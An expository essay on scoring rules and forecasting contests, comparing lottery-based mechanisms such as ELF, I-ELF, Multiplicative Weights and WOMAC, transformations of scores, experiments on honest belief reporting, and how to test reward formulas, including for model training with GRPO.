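Witkowski and colleagues start from a method that Kilgour and Gerchak published in 2004, in *Elicitation of probabilities using competitive scoring rules*. Like Metaculus's Peer score, it gives each forecaster her own proper score minus the average score of the others. Her report can't change their scores, so honest reporting still maximizes her expected score. The differences add up to zero, so the organizer pays nothing overall, but anyone who scores below the others' average owes money.

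In a contest with a single prize, nobody should have to pay. Witkowski and colleagues therefore turn the differences into chances of winning. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, starts each of the n forecasters with a chance of 1/n and then adjusts it:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The organizer draws the winner using these chances, which add up to 1 because the differences add up to zero. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, as quadratic scores do, each chance lies between 0 and 2/n.

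Take again the two forecasters who believe that an event has a probability of 0.8 and 0.9. The second reports honestly. Here are the first forecaster's chances of winning under ELF:

| Her report | If it happens | If not | Expected, by her own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.485 | 0.585 | **0.505** |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.494 |

In the standard contest, changing her report from 0.8 to 0.95 raised the first forecaster's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.8. Under ELF, the same change lowers her chance slightly. If both forecasters are honest, the second also expects to win with probability 0.505. In a two-person ELF contest, an honest forecaster who believes the event has probability p expects to win with probability ½ + ½(p − q)² against a rival who reports q, so whenever two honest forecasters disagree, each thinks she has a small edge.

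ELF also gives cautious forecasters a chance to win when they would have none in the standard contest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a true probability of 0.5, for which Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the most accurate, but she can't win the standard contest, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. Under ELF, she wins with probability 0.387 whether or not the event happens, while Bob and Charlie each win with probability 0.307 on average.

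### What the lottery protects

With several events, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning across the events. The organizer can get the same result by picking one event at random and holding the lottery on it. Either way, a forecaster's chance of winning is a linear function of her total score, so honest reporting is her best strategy no matter how the events are correlated.

Honesty also remains best if a forecaster thinks her rivals know more than she does. This isn't true of every rule that subtracts rivals' scores. Witkowski and colleagues examine an earlier design with four forecasters, in which two are compared with each other and the reports of the other two set how much the comparison counts. In their example, the first forecaster's evidence is wrong 20% of the time and everyone else's is wrong 30% of the time. Her evidence leads her to believe 0.8. If the event happens,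 the others are likely to have reported high probabilities, which makes a point of score worth 0.6. If it doesn't, a point is worth only about 0.448. The tilted belief is therefore

0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.448) ≈ 0.843,

and she does best to report that, even though she is the best informed of the four. ELF avoids the problem because it adds and subtracts rivals' scores but never multiplies by anything that depends on their reports.

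A forecaster's attitude to risk doesn't matter either. She wins the prize or she doesn't, so she only needs to prefer a higher chance of winning to a lower one. A lottery can also make risk attitude irrelevant when there is only one forecaster.

Witkowski and colleagues point out that a simpler lottery works in prediction markets that use play money. The organizer can give each trader a chance of winning the prize proportional to their balance, so traders want to maximize their expected balance. Dividing by the total is harmless here because the total amount of play money is fixed as long as none leaves the market, whereas the sum of everyone's proper scores is not.

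### What the lottery costs

ELF needs a bounded score. Under the log score, which is unbounded, one confident mistake could make the formula give a forecaster a negative chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues, who designed ELF, prove that under mild conditions no strictly incentive-compatible contest can always favor the more accurate forecaster, as measured by an unbounded score.

The choice of score can change who counts as more accurate. If an event's true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.51 has a higher expected quadratic score than a report of 0.9, but under the spherical score, another bounded proper rule, 0.9 has the higher expected score. An organizer who prefers the log score could allow only reports between 0.1% and 99.9%, which bounds the score without clipping. But she would have to divide the scores by about 6.9 to fit them between 0 and 1, so ordinary differences between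 forecasters would hardly affect the lottery.

The more serious drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. Her chance of winning can't exceed 2/n, which is 2% in a field of 100, even if she is always right and everyone else is always wrong. Adding events doesn't raise this limit, because her overall chance is the average of her chances on each event, and each of those is at most 2/n. More accurate forecasters do have better chances than less accurate ones. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no other incentive-compatible rule is more likely to pick the more accurate one, among rules that treat forecasters alike, respond smoothly to reports and always favor greater accuracy.

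In a large field, honest reporting still gives a forecaster the best chance of winning, but only by a very small margin. Suppose 100 people compete for $10,000 and one of them misreports every probability by 0.1. Her average score falls by 0.01, and her chance of winning falls by 0.0001, which is worth $1. The incentive to research the questions is just as weak. A forecaster who enters under two names also nearly doubles her chance of winning.

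### One lottery per event

Witkowski and colleagues' second mechanism, Independent-Event Lotteries (I-ELF), can find the best forecaster. The organizer holds a separate ELF lottery for each event, and the forecaster who wins the most lotteries takes the prize. The organizer can also rank everyone by lotteries won and pay several prizes. Forecasts can arrive at different times, but the organizer must wait for the last one before drawing any winners.

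The more accurate forecaster has a better chance in the average lottery, so with enough independent events she almost certainly wins the most lotteries. That can take tens of thousands of events. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.8, and one forecaster always reports 0.8 while the other always reports 0.9. Under I-ELF, the one who reports 0.8 wins 50.5% of the lotteries on average, and she needs about 27,000 events to have a 95% chance of winning overall. In a standard contest with the same honest reports, she would need only about 170, because there are no lotteries to add noise.

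I-ELF keeps forecasters honest only if their beliefs about different events are independent. A forecaster's chance of winning an event's lottery is a linear function of her score on that event, but the value of winning it depends on how she does in the other lotteries. If the event's outcome wouldn't change her beliefs about the other lotteries, winning this one is worth the same either way, and she should report her true belief. Otherwise, the value of winning can depend on the outcome, which can give her a reason to misreport.

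For example, suppose three questions always resolve the same way. A forecaster believes the answer will be yes with probability 0.7, and her only rival reports 0.1 on all three. If she reports 0.7 and the answer is yes, she has an 86% chance of winning each lottery and will probably win at least two, so a slightly higher score hardly helps. If the answer is no, her chance in each lottery is only 26%, and a higher score helps more. Reporting 0.6 on each question therefore raises her chance of winning the contest from 71.3% to 71.8%. Under the original ELF, honest reporting would still be best.

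The two mechanisms are easy to confuse because later papers often call I-ELF "ELF". Frongillo and colleagues describe ELF as awarding one point per event, so their results are about I-ELF. Their statement that ELF's guarantee of honesty fails for correlated events is also true only of I-ELF. The names may have become mixed up because a 2018 conference version by Witkowski and colleagues dealt only with independent events.

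Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of events I-ELF needs grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues had shown only that n² log n is enough. An example with one perfect forecaster and 99 who are always completely wrong shows why the number can't be much lower. The perfect forecaster has only a 2% chance of winning each event's lottery, and each of the others has a chance just under 1%. Over 50 events she wins one lottery on average, while at least one of the 99 is almost certain to win two or more. Frongillo and colleagues extend this lower limit to every truthful rule that treats forecasters alike and awards one point per event by lottery.

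### Giving higher totals better odds

Frongillo and colleagues accept reports that are only close to honest so that the contest needs fewer events. They use a machine learning method called Follow the Regularized Leader. If an algorithm choosing between several advisers always follows the one with the best record, a tiny change in the scores can switch its choice completely. Regularization penalizes putting too much weight on one adviser, so the choice changes gradually.

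In a contest, the method picks the winning chances π₁ to πₙ that maximize

η × (π₁T₁ + … + πₙTₙ) − penalty(π),

where Tᵢ is forecaster i's total quadratic score and η is a number that the organizer sets in advance. With a standard penalty based on entropy, which is smallest when all the chances are equal, the solution is

chance that i wins = exp(ηTᵢ) / [exp(ηT₁) + … + exp(ηTₙ)].

This version is called Multiplicative Weights. If η is very large, the highest total almost always wins, as in the standard contest. If η is close to zero, everyone has nearly the same chance of winning. Frongillo and colleagues also show that an organizer can get a similar guarantee by adding random noise to the totals and choosing the highest.

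The formula looks like the exponential rule that Metaculus abandoned, but one question can change each total quadratic score by at most 1, so when η is small it can change the value of a point only slightly. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if η is below ¼, any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is strictly worse than some other report, whatever her rivals do. Their proof assumes that her rivals' reports are fixed and that events are independent, which is more than the proof for ELF assumes.

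The tilted belief shows how large the distortion is. If a forecaster's chance of winning is h and all her rivals report q on a question, her best report r satisfies approximately

log-odds of r = log-odds of p + 2η(1 − 2h)(r − q).

As in the standard contest, a forecaster has reason to shift her forecast away from her rivals' if she is likely to lose and toward theirs if she is likely to win, but here η limits the effect however far ahead or behind she is.

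A small η also makes the contest hard to tell from a raffle. The next table assumes 50 questions. The third column gives the best report for a belief of 0.7 when all rivals report 0.6 and the forecaster's chance of winning is small. The last column compares an average entrant with someone who scores 0.05 points more per question.

| η | Guaranteed distance from belief | Best report | How many times as likely to win |
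|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.700 | 1.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.702 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.709 | 1.65 |
| 1 | none | 0.764 | 12.2 |

In this example, the distortion is much smaller than the guarantee allows, so an organizer could use a larger η than the theorem supports and probably still get nearly honest forecasts. Frongillo and colleagues suggest that a smaller η would also help by giving forecasters less reason to spend time modeling their rivals.

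### How many events it takes

Frongillo and colleagues count a winner as near-best if her accuracy is within ε of the best forecaster's, where accuracy is 1 minus the average squared distance between her beliefs and the true probabilities. Multiplicative Weights picks such a winner with probability at least 1 − δ if there are at least

200 ln(2n/δ) / ε²

events and η is ε/40. The number of events grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. No rule can do better than this apart from the constant factor, even if the organizer somehow knows everyone's true beliefs.

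But the constant factor matters a great deal. The table shows how many events are enough, by the paper's proofs, for a 95% chance of success with an ε of 0.1.

| Forecasters | Standard contest, if all are honest | I-ELF | Multiplicative Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 440,000 | 170,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 5.6 million | 210,000 |

With fewer than about 40 forecasters, I-ELF has the better guarantee. All of these numbers are upper bounds, and the true requirements may be much lower, but loose proofs don't explain all of them. If one of 100 forecasters is more accurate than each of the others by 0.1, Multiplicative Weights with an η of 0.0025 needs about 30,000 events to give her a 95% chance of winning. An ε of 0.1 is also lenient. If the best forecaster is perfect, someone whose probabilities are all off by 0.3 still counts as near-best.

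For events correlated in groups of up to b, Frongillo et al. prove a guarantee for Multiplicative Weights. It requires that all the events outside an event's group together change its probability by less than ε/20, and that the organizer make η smaller in proportion to b. For 100 forecasters and the same targets, the bound is about 390,000 events when b is 1 and 39 million when b is 10. With an ε of 0.1, a national swing that moved the probability of every local election result by one percentage point would exceed the ε/20 limit.

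### Scoring against other forecasters

Srinivasan and colleagues take a different approach, because they think organizers won't accept a lottery. Their mechanism is called WOMAC, for Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd. Since nobody can score forecasters against the true probabilities, WOMAC estimates these from the other forecasters' reports. In the version that they prefer, the organizer does the following for each forecaster and each question:

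1. Set aside that forecaster's reports and that question's outcome.
2. Rank the other forecasters by their squared error on the remaining questions.
3. Average the top group's reports on the question that was set aside. This average is the reference.
4. Charge the forecaster the squared distance between her report and the reference.

The forecaster with the lowest total penalty wins. In the earlier example, an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens. Scored against the outcome, a report of 0.06 gets a penalty of 0.88 and a report of 0.4 gets only 0.36. Scored against a reference of 0.04 instead, the same reports get penalties of 0.0004 and 0.13, so the better forecaster has the lower penalty.

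Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the best forecaster is more likely to win if the reference is less noisy. But the theorem assumes that everyone reports honestly and that errors in the reference are unrelated to the forecasters' own errors. The second assumption is doubtful for WOMAC, which builds the reference from the contestants' own reports. Contestants who read the same misleading news story may all err in the same direction, and the reference will then err that way too.

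The researchers tested WOMAC on two sets of past forecasts. One came from the blog Astral Codex Ten's 2023 contest, with 50 questions and the 1,683 people who answered all of them. The other came from a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, with 58 questions and 304 people. They scored everyone on random samples of 5 to 40 questions, drawing 150 samples of each size. They then checked how well those scores predicted each person's squared error on ten other questions. In both datasets, WOMAC scores predicted that error better than ordinary squared error scores did. The advantage was smaller in the IARPA data, and in the blog's contest it shrank as the number of questions grew. Averaging the forecasts of roughly the top 5% of forecasters worked best, though the exact cut-off made little difference.

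This is good evidence that WOMAC measures skill more efficiently in short contests. It isn't evidence about honesty, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge, because none of the participants knew they would be scored this way. They also haven't proved that honesty is an equilibrium under WOMAC itself. Because the rule is deterministic, it can't be strictly incentive compatible in the sense that ELF is.

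WOMAC may lead forecasters to predict each other instead of the events. The researchers reply that it chooses the reference group by its accuracy on real outcomes, so a forecaster should expect a reference close to the best available estimate. But she may have good reason to expect the reference to differ from her own belief. In the earlier example about economic growth, the public estimate is 2%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and her honest forecast is 3%. She expects the others' private evidence to average 3%. If they are honest and their evidence is as good as hers, they will give half the weight to the public estimate, so she expects their forecasts to average 2.5%. She would therefore minimize her expected penalty by reporting 2.5% instead of 3%.

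If the others reason the same way, they will also move closer to the public estimate, and she should then move further toward it. Choosing the most accurate people for the reference may counteract this, but nobody has shown by how much. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that there is an honest equilibrium when the true probabilities are known. Their main example avoids the problem by assuming that forecasters start with no prior information about the answer. They consider this realistic because forecasters think about each question on its own, but it seems less realistic when everyone has read the same polls or market prices.

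A forecaster in the top group also affects her rivals' references, so she could in principle misreport to worsen their scores. Her influence would be tiny in a group of 84, about 5% of the 1,683 entrants, but it might not be in a small contest.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Is honesty best? | Main assumptions | Role of chance | Events needed to find a near-best forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
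| Standard contest | No, though nearly in some close two-person contests | The two are unsure of the outcomes and of each other's reports | None | Order log n, if all are honest |
| ELF | Yes, strictly | Bounded score | One draw | No number guarantees it; the best forecaster's chance is at most 2/n |
| I-ELF | Yes, strictly | Bounded score; independent beliefs across events | One draw per event | Order n log n |
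| Multiplicative Weights | Nearly, within 4η | Quadratic score; rivals' reports fixed; independent events, or limited correlation with a smaller η | One weighted draw | Order log n, with a large constant |
| WOMAC | Unproved | Independent, similar questions; a reliable top group | None | No proved number; it beat the standard score on samples of 5 to 40 questions |

None of these rules is both proven to keep forecasts honest and reliable at selecting a good forecaster in a contest of ordinary length. Frongillo and colleagues leave open whether an exactly honest rule could need only on the order of log n events.

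### Why organizers keep the standard contest

Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no meaningful competition that had ever used ELF or the mechanism based on Follow the Regularized Leader, which they attribute to the randomness. The calculations can't be the obstacle, since Witkowski and colleagues note that a standard spreadsheet can run both of their lotteries even for very large contests.

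The 2025 contest run by Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus had 2,975 entrants, so ELF's lottery would have given even a perfect forecaster at most a 0.07% chance of winning. An organizer would struggle to persuade skilled people to spend weeks on such a contest, or to convince the public that the winner deserved the title. Multiplicative Weights could favor the leaders more strongly, but only with an η that weakens its guarantee of honesty.

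If the prize is money, the organizer could avoid the draw by paying each entrant her ELF chance times the prize. Anyone who values every dollar equally should then report honestly. But with a $10,000 prize and 2,975 entrants, everyone would receive between zero and $6.72, and someone who copied the crowd would get about $3.36. Witkowski and colleagues explain that organizers prefer a single large prize because it attracts more attention than many small payments, costs less to administer and can be legally simpler.

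Contests in 2026 still ranked people by their scores. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, the forecasts standing on January 17 were to determine the rankings and the division of a $10,000 prize pool. RAND, a policy research organization, ran a 21-question student contest with Metaculus in which the top five on the accuracy leaderboard received $927, $785, $774, $752 and $615. These prizes fall gradually, so forecasters have less reason to gamble on first place than in a winner-take-all contest, but the prizes still depend on more than a forecaster's own proper score.

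Kilgour and Gerchak's subtraction is the part of this research in everyday use. Metaculus's Peer score uses it, though Metaculus then squares each forecaster's total to divide the prize money.

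## What keeps estimates honest when there is no contest?

A forecaster with no rivals may still care about a nonlinear function of her total score. She may dislike risk, so that each extra dollar matters less to her than the last, or a bonus formula or training program may transform the total in a way the designer can't change. The designer can still choose which number is transformed, and this is often enough to make truthful estimates her best choice.

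### Undoing a known transformation

If the designer knows the transformation g, he can apply its inverse to the total first. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010), in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, state the principle for an expert with a known utility function. If a rule is proper for someone who values every dollar equally, applying the inverse of the expert's utility function to its scores makes it proper for the expert. The same method works for a total, because if the designer submits g⁻¹(T), the forecaster receives g(g⁻¹(T)) = T.

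If a program will transform the total score, the scorer has to apply the inverse transformation to the total, not to each component score. Suppose the program takes the square root of the total he submits, and a forecaster believes that two independent events each have a probability of 0.7. If he adds her quadratic scores and squares the sum, she does best by reporting 0.7 for both events. If he squares each score before adding, the square root doesn't cancel the squares, and the best single probability for her to report for both events is about 0.80.

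Liu and Saona's risk-averse analyst, who gives a project a 75% chance of success and earns 100 times the quadratic score S, illustrates the method. Suppose she maximizes the expected value of −10^(−z/100), where z is the payment, so that an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth about 26 to her. An investor who knows this can instead pay her −100 log₁₀(1 − 0.9S), which also runs from 0 to 100. In the table, a payment's worth is the certain amount she would accept in its place.

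| Report | 100S if success | 100S if failure | Worth to her | Adjusted, if success | Adjusted, if failure | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| 0.63 | 86.3 | 60.3 | **78.2** | 65.1 | 34.0 | 55.0 |
| 0.75 | 93.8 | 43.8 | just under 75 | 80.6 | 21.7 | **57.1** |
| 0.90 | 99.0 | 19.0 | 62.3 | 96.3 | 8.1 | 53.9 |

Under the usual payment, she does best to report about 0.63. The adjusted payment makes 0.75 her best report.

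As Liu and Saona note, the method requires every possible score to lie in the range of the transformation. A square root is never negative, for example, so it cannot equal a sum of log scores, which is never positive. Adding a constant to the total fixes this if the total has a lower limit. Restricting reports to between 0.1% and 99.9% keeps each log score above −7, so the designer can add 7 points per question and then square the result.

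The transformation must also give different rewards for different totals. A cap doesn't, so the designer can't undo it, but he can sometimes stay below it. Two quadratic scores add up to at most 2, so under a cap of 1.6 he can multiply the total by 0.8 before submitting it. This weakens every incentive by a fifth and distorts none of them. (A carefully designed truncated sum can also stay honest for the beliefs it was built for.)

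A fixed pass mark turns every total into one of two rewards, so no pass mark can ensure that forecasters always do strictly better by reporting their true beliefs than by reporting anything else. This follows from the counting argument that Witkowski and colleagues use for contests.

### When the designer doesn't know the curve

A designer who knows only that the forecaster isn't extremely risk-averse can reduce the stakes. If the investor pays 10 times the quadratic score instead of 100 times, the same analyst's best report rises from about 0.63 to 0.73, because her utility function is nearly straight over the smaller range of payments. Chambers and colleagues construct a scoring rule that keeps every misreport within a fixed limit, given an upper limit on risk aversion. However, lower stakes also give her less reason to research the question.

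Fixed payments reveal very little about forecasters' estimates if there is no limit on how risk-averse forecasters can be. Liu and Saona prove this for an event with two outcomes and for people with exponential utility, such as the analyst. A single payment rule that keeps honesty optimal for every degree of risk aversion can take only two forms, apart from some freedom at reports of exactly 0 and 1. Either the payment doesn't depend on the report, or the forecaster gets a high amount if the outcome she called more likely occurs and a low amount if it doesn't. Under the rule with two amounts, an analyst who believes 75% earns the same by reporting 60%, 75% or 90%, so the investor learns only that she considers success more likely than failure.

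The proof starts with someone so risk-averse that she looks only at the lowest payment each report could bring. She will be honest only if that lowest payment is the same for every report. If two reports pay this minimum in the same outcome, they must also pay equally in the other outcome, since otherwise everyone would choose the one that pays more. So there are at most two pairs of payments, one for each outcome in which the minimum could occur. Someone who considers both outcomes equally likely must be indifferent between the two pairs, so their high payments must be equal too.

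Allowing for other kinds of utility can't help the designer, because his rule would still have to work for these people. According to Liu and Saona, Lambert reached a similar conclusion in 2011 for much broader classes of preferences. Lambert also found that a designer can elicit exact probabilities if he pays with a chance to win a fixed prize.

### Paying with a chance of a prize

To pay by lottery, the designer converts the total into the probability of winning a fixed prize. With m quadratic scores, the forecaster wins a prize A with probability T/m and otherwise gets nothing. If she values money according to an increasing function g, she expects

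g(0) + [g(A) − g(0)] × E[T]/m.

Only the values of g at zero and at A matter, however curved g is. The expression is linear in the expected total, so honest reports maximize it. The same method works when g is part of a program, with the designer submitting A with probability T/m and zero otherwise.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, carry out the lottery with a random pass mark. The forecaster reports, the event happens or doesn't, and the organizer then draws a number K uniformly between zero and a limit at least as high as any possible penalty. She wins if her penalty is below K. Suppose she gives each of two independent events a probability of 0.7, and her penalty is the sum of her squared errors. Here is her chance of winning under a fixed mark of 0.25 and under a mark drawn between 0 and 2:

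| Reports | Fixed mark of 0.25 | Random mark |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.49 | **0.79** |
| (1, 0.5) | **0.70** | 0.725 |
| (1, 1) | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.75 |

The theorem applies even when the report is a list of estimates and the events are correlated, but it requires a bounded penalty. If a penalty could exceed the highest possible K, the excess would not affect the lottery, and the forecaster would face a floor on her total score. Hossain and Okui also show that the method works for some people who don't maximize expected utility. They need only prefer a higher chance of winning. Even someone who misjudges the weight of small probabilities has this preference, provided that she doesn't regard losing the lottery as a gain.

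Edi Karni published another lottery in 2009. The organizer draws a number x between 0 and 1. If x is below the forecaster's report r, she wins the prize if the event happens. Otherwise she wins with probability x. If she believes the event has probability p, her overall chance of winning is pr + (1 − r²)/2, which is highest at r = p. This chance equals half of her expected quadratic score plus p/2, which her report can't change, so Karni's lottery gives the same incentive as the quadratic one at half the strength.

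The final random draw is essential. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, adapts Karni's method to questions such as "what is the median?" and considers paying the expert the average value of the last draw in cash instead of running it. By the paper's formula, an expert whose utility is the square root of money would then report the 71st percentile, whereas with the draw she reports the median.

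No lottery helps if the forecaster has an outside stake in the event. Suppose her utility is the square root of her money, the prize is 100, and she will receive another 100 from elsewhere if the event happens. Winning the prize then adds 4.1 to her utility if the event happens and 10 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she reports 0.49, according to the formula for the tilted belief. Hossain and Okui cite a 1995 result by Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can solve this problem without complete knowledge of her utility function.

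### Paying for one estimate at random

A designer can also draw one question at random and base the reward only on the score S for that question. If the reward is g(S), the forecaster's expected reward is the average of the expected g(S) over all the questions. Each report again appears in only one term of that average, so her score on one question gives her no reason to change her report on another, even if the events are correlated.

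The distortion within each question remains. If g is the square root, her best report for a belief of 0.7 is 0.653 on every question. With many questions, taking the square root of the whole total distorts her reports less. If she gives ten independent events a probability of 0.7 each, her ten quadratic scores add up to about 7.9. The square root is nearly straight around that total, so her best report is about 0.695.

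Scoring one randomly chosen question works when the transformation is harmless on a single question, as is the function that turns a quadratic score into a log score. If g is unknown, the designer can combine random selection with a lottery by drawing one question and using its score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. Averaged over the draw, the forecaster's chance of winning is the same as in a lottery based on the total score.

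### Why a lottery doesn't fix GRPO

A lottery leaves GRPO's divisor, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, dependent on the outcome.

Suppose each answer's quadratic score is its chance of getting a reward of 1 instead of 0, with a separate draw for each answer. In a large group whose reports cluster near 0.7, 91% of the answers get the reward if the event happens and 51% if it doesn't. The standard deviations of the rewards are then 0.29 and 0.50. Normalization divides by the standard deviation, so a point of score counts 1.75 times as much if the event happens. If the true probability is 0.7, the report with the highest expected normalized reward has odds of 2.33 × 1.75 ≈ 4.08, which is a probability of 0.80.

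Without the lottery, the first target was 0.845 and the reports went all the way to certainty, whereas with it they settle at about 0.90. The lottery weakens the distortion but adds a lot of noise to the rewards. Leaving out the division removes the distortion without adding noise.

### Do people answer honestly under a lottery?

Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students in Japan, who gave the probability of drawing a certain color from an urn whose contents they knew. After ten practice rounds, each student answered one question under the lottery and one under quadratic payments in money. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 10 percentage points under the lottery and 13 under the money payments. When the true probability rose by 10 points, reports rose by an average of 9.2 points under the lottery and 8.4 under the money payments. Risk-averse students stayed closer to 50% only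 under the money payments, as the theory predicts.

The lottery therefore did better, though the students still weren't fully honest. But Hossain and Okui report that an earlier experiment led Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink to conclude in 1999 that lottery prizes moved people further from risk-neutral behavior than money did.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report more honestly when they understand the lottery's incentives. They told students in Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked the red urn rather than the blue one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) and asked them to report it. The quadratic score set their probability of winning $8, and the researchers paid for one of three guesses in two of the ten rounds. Each version of the experiment had 59 or 60 participants, all of whom learned that an accurate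 report would give them the best chance of winning.

| What else participants learned | False reports | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% | Of these, moved toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A verbal description of the lottery | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
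| Nothing | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

The last two columns are shares of all reports in rounds where the chance wasn't 50%. Precise information about the incentives more than doubled the share of false reports in those rounds. In another version, participants saw their chances of winning only after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

The numbers on the screen make a false report look attractive. Suppose someone knows that the urn has an 80% chance of being red. If she reports 80%, her chance of winning is 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. If she reports 70%, these become 91% and 51%. The false report therefore loses her 5 percentage points if the urn is red and gains her 15 if it is blue, but red is four times as likely. Her overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%, which lowers her average winnings by 8 cents.

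Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict their false reports. The calculator helped only partly, so difficulty in combining the two chances can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also had 162 other people choose between pairs of winning chances, without asking them for a probability. Most failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance. When the probability of red was 20%, 51% chose a pair that was too evenly balanced.

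Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition and asked participants how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. Without the exact incentives, women's answers were 15 percentage points lower than men's after allowing for performance. With them, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

Later work supports the finding but questions how general it is. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull toward 50%, which checks the calculations but doesn't test new people. Healy and Kagel collected new data and found very little misreporting on easy questions, including under the lottery. Most of their participants told the truth even under a payment rule that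 didn't reward it. When they repeated the Pittsburgh experiment, the results depended on the design of the screen. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered another repetition with new participants, completed in October 2025.

Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) offer a different explanation. They found that people's reports lean toward the middle of the available range even when neither incentives nor hedging can be the cause. People may well have this habit, but it can't explain why the pull toward the middle in Pittsburgh was so much stronger when participants saw the exact payments.

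On this evidence, the safest way to question people is to tell them truthfully that accuracy gives them the best chance of winning, describe the lottery in words, and keep payoff tables off the answer screen. Incentives may matter less than the theory suggests. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several lottery methods online with simply asking, and found that the theoretically better methods didn't always produce better data. Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions, such as whether a probability exceeds 30%, because they allow simpler and sharper incentives.

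### Checking a reward before using it

A designer can test most reward formulas in a few minutes without deriving anything. He chooses beliefs for two or three events, lists every combination of outcomes with its probability, and computes the expected reward for every set of reports on a fine grid. If the reports with the highest expected reward differ from the beliefs, the formula rewards dishonesty. With two events and reports in steps of one percentage point, there are 10,201 pairs of reports and four outcomes, so the test requires about 41,000 reward calculations.

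Here are the results for two independent events with believed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. T is the sum of the quadratic scores, and the pass marks apply to the sum of the squared errors.

| Reward | Best reports | Expected reward at best | Expected reward if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.80, 0.60 | 1.600 | 1.600 |
| Square of T | 0.88, 0.64 | 2.646 | 2.627 |
| Square root of T | 0.77, 0.59 | 1.2608 | 1.2602 |
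| Pass if the errors are at most 0.25 | 1, 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Pass if the errors are below a random mark between 0 and 2 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last two columns matter as much as the reports. Under the square root, the best misreport raises the expected reward by only 0.04%. Few people would notice that gain, though a model might still learn to exploit it over a long training run. Under the fixed pass mark, the best misreport raises the chance of passing by two thirds.

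The test needs to include beliefs other than 50%, because symmetry can make an honest report of 50% optimal under a formula that distorts every other belief. It should also include correlated events and any points the forecaster may already have. The program has to search the whole grid, since a report that beats its neighbors can still be far from the best. A full grid is impossible with ten estimates, so the designer can instead vary one report while keeping the others honest. This may reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because a forecaster might gain only by changing several reports together.

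When a training method compares a model's answers with each other, the reward also depends on how those answers vary, so the designer needs a trial run. He can write prompts about synthetic events with known probabilities, draw the outcomes at random, and train the model on the outcomes alone. Bereket and Leskovec's made-up questions worked this way. He can then compare each reported probability with the true one. With real events, he would have to estimate the error from outcomes, and even 400 events with a probability of 70% would leave a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

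The designer should track calibration as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the harm that dividing by the standard deviation did in Bereket and Leskovec's test. The trial should use as many estimates per answer as the real task, since that number affects the distortion, and it should run long enough for the reported probabilities to settle. A model that passes can still be miscalibrated on real questions, where it also has to judge the evidence, so the designer needs a held-out set of real questions too.
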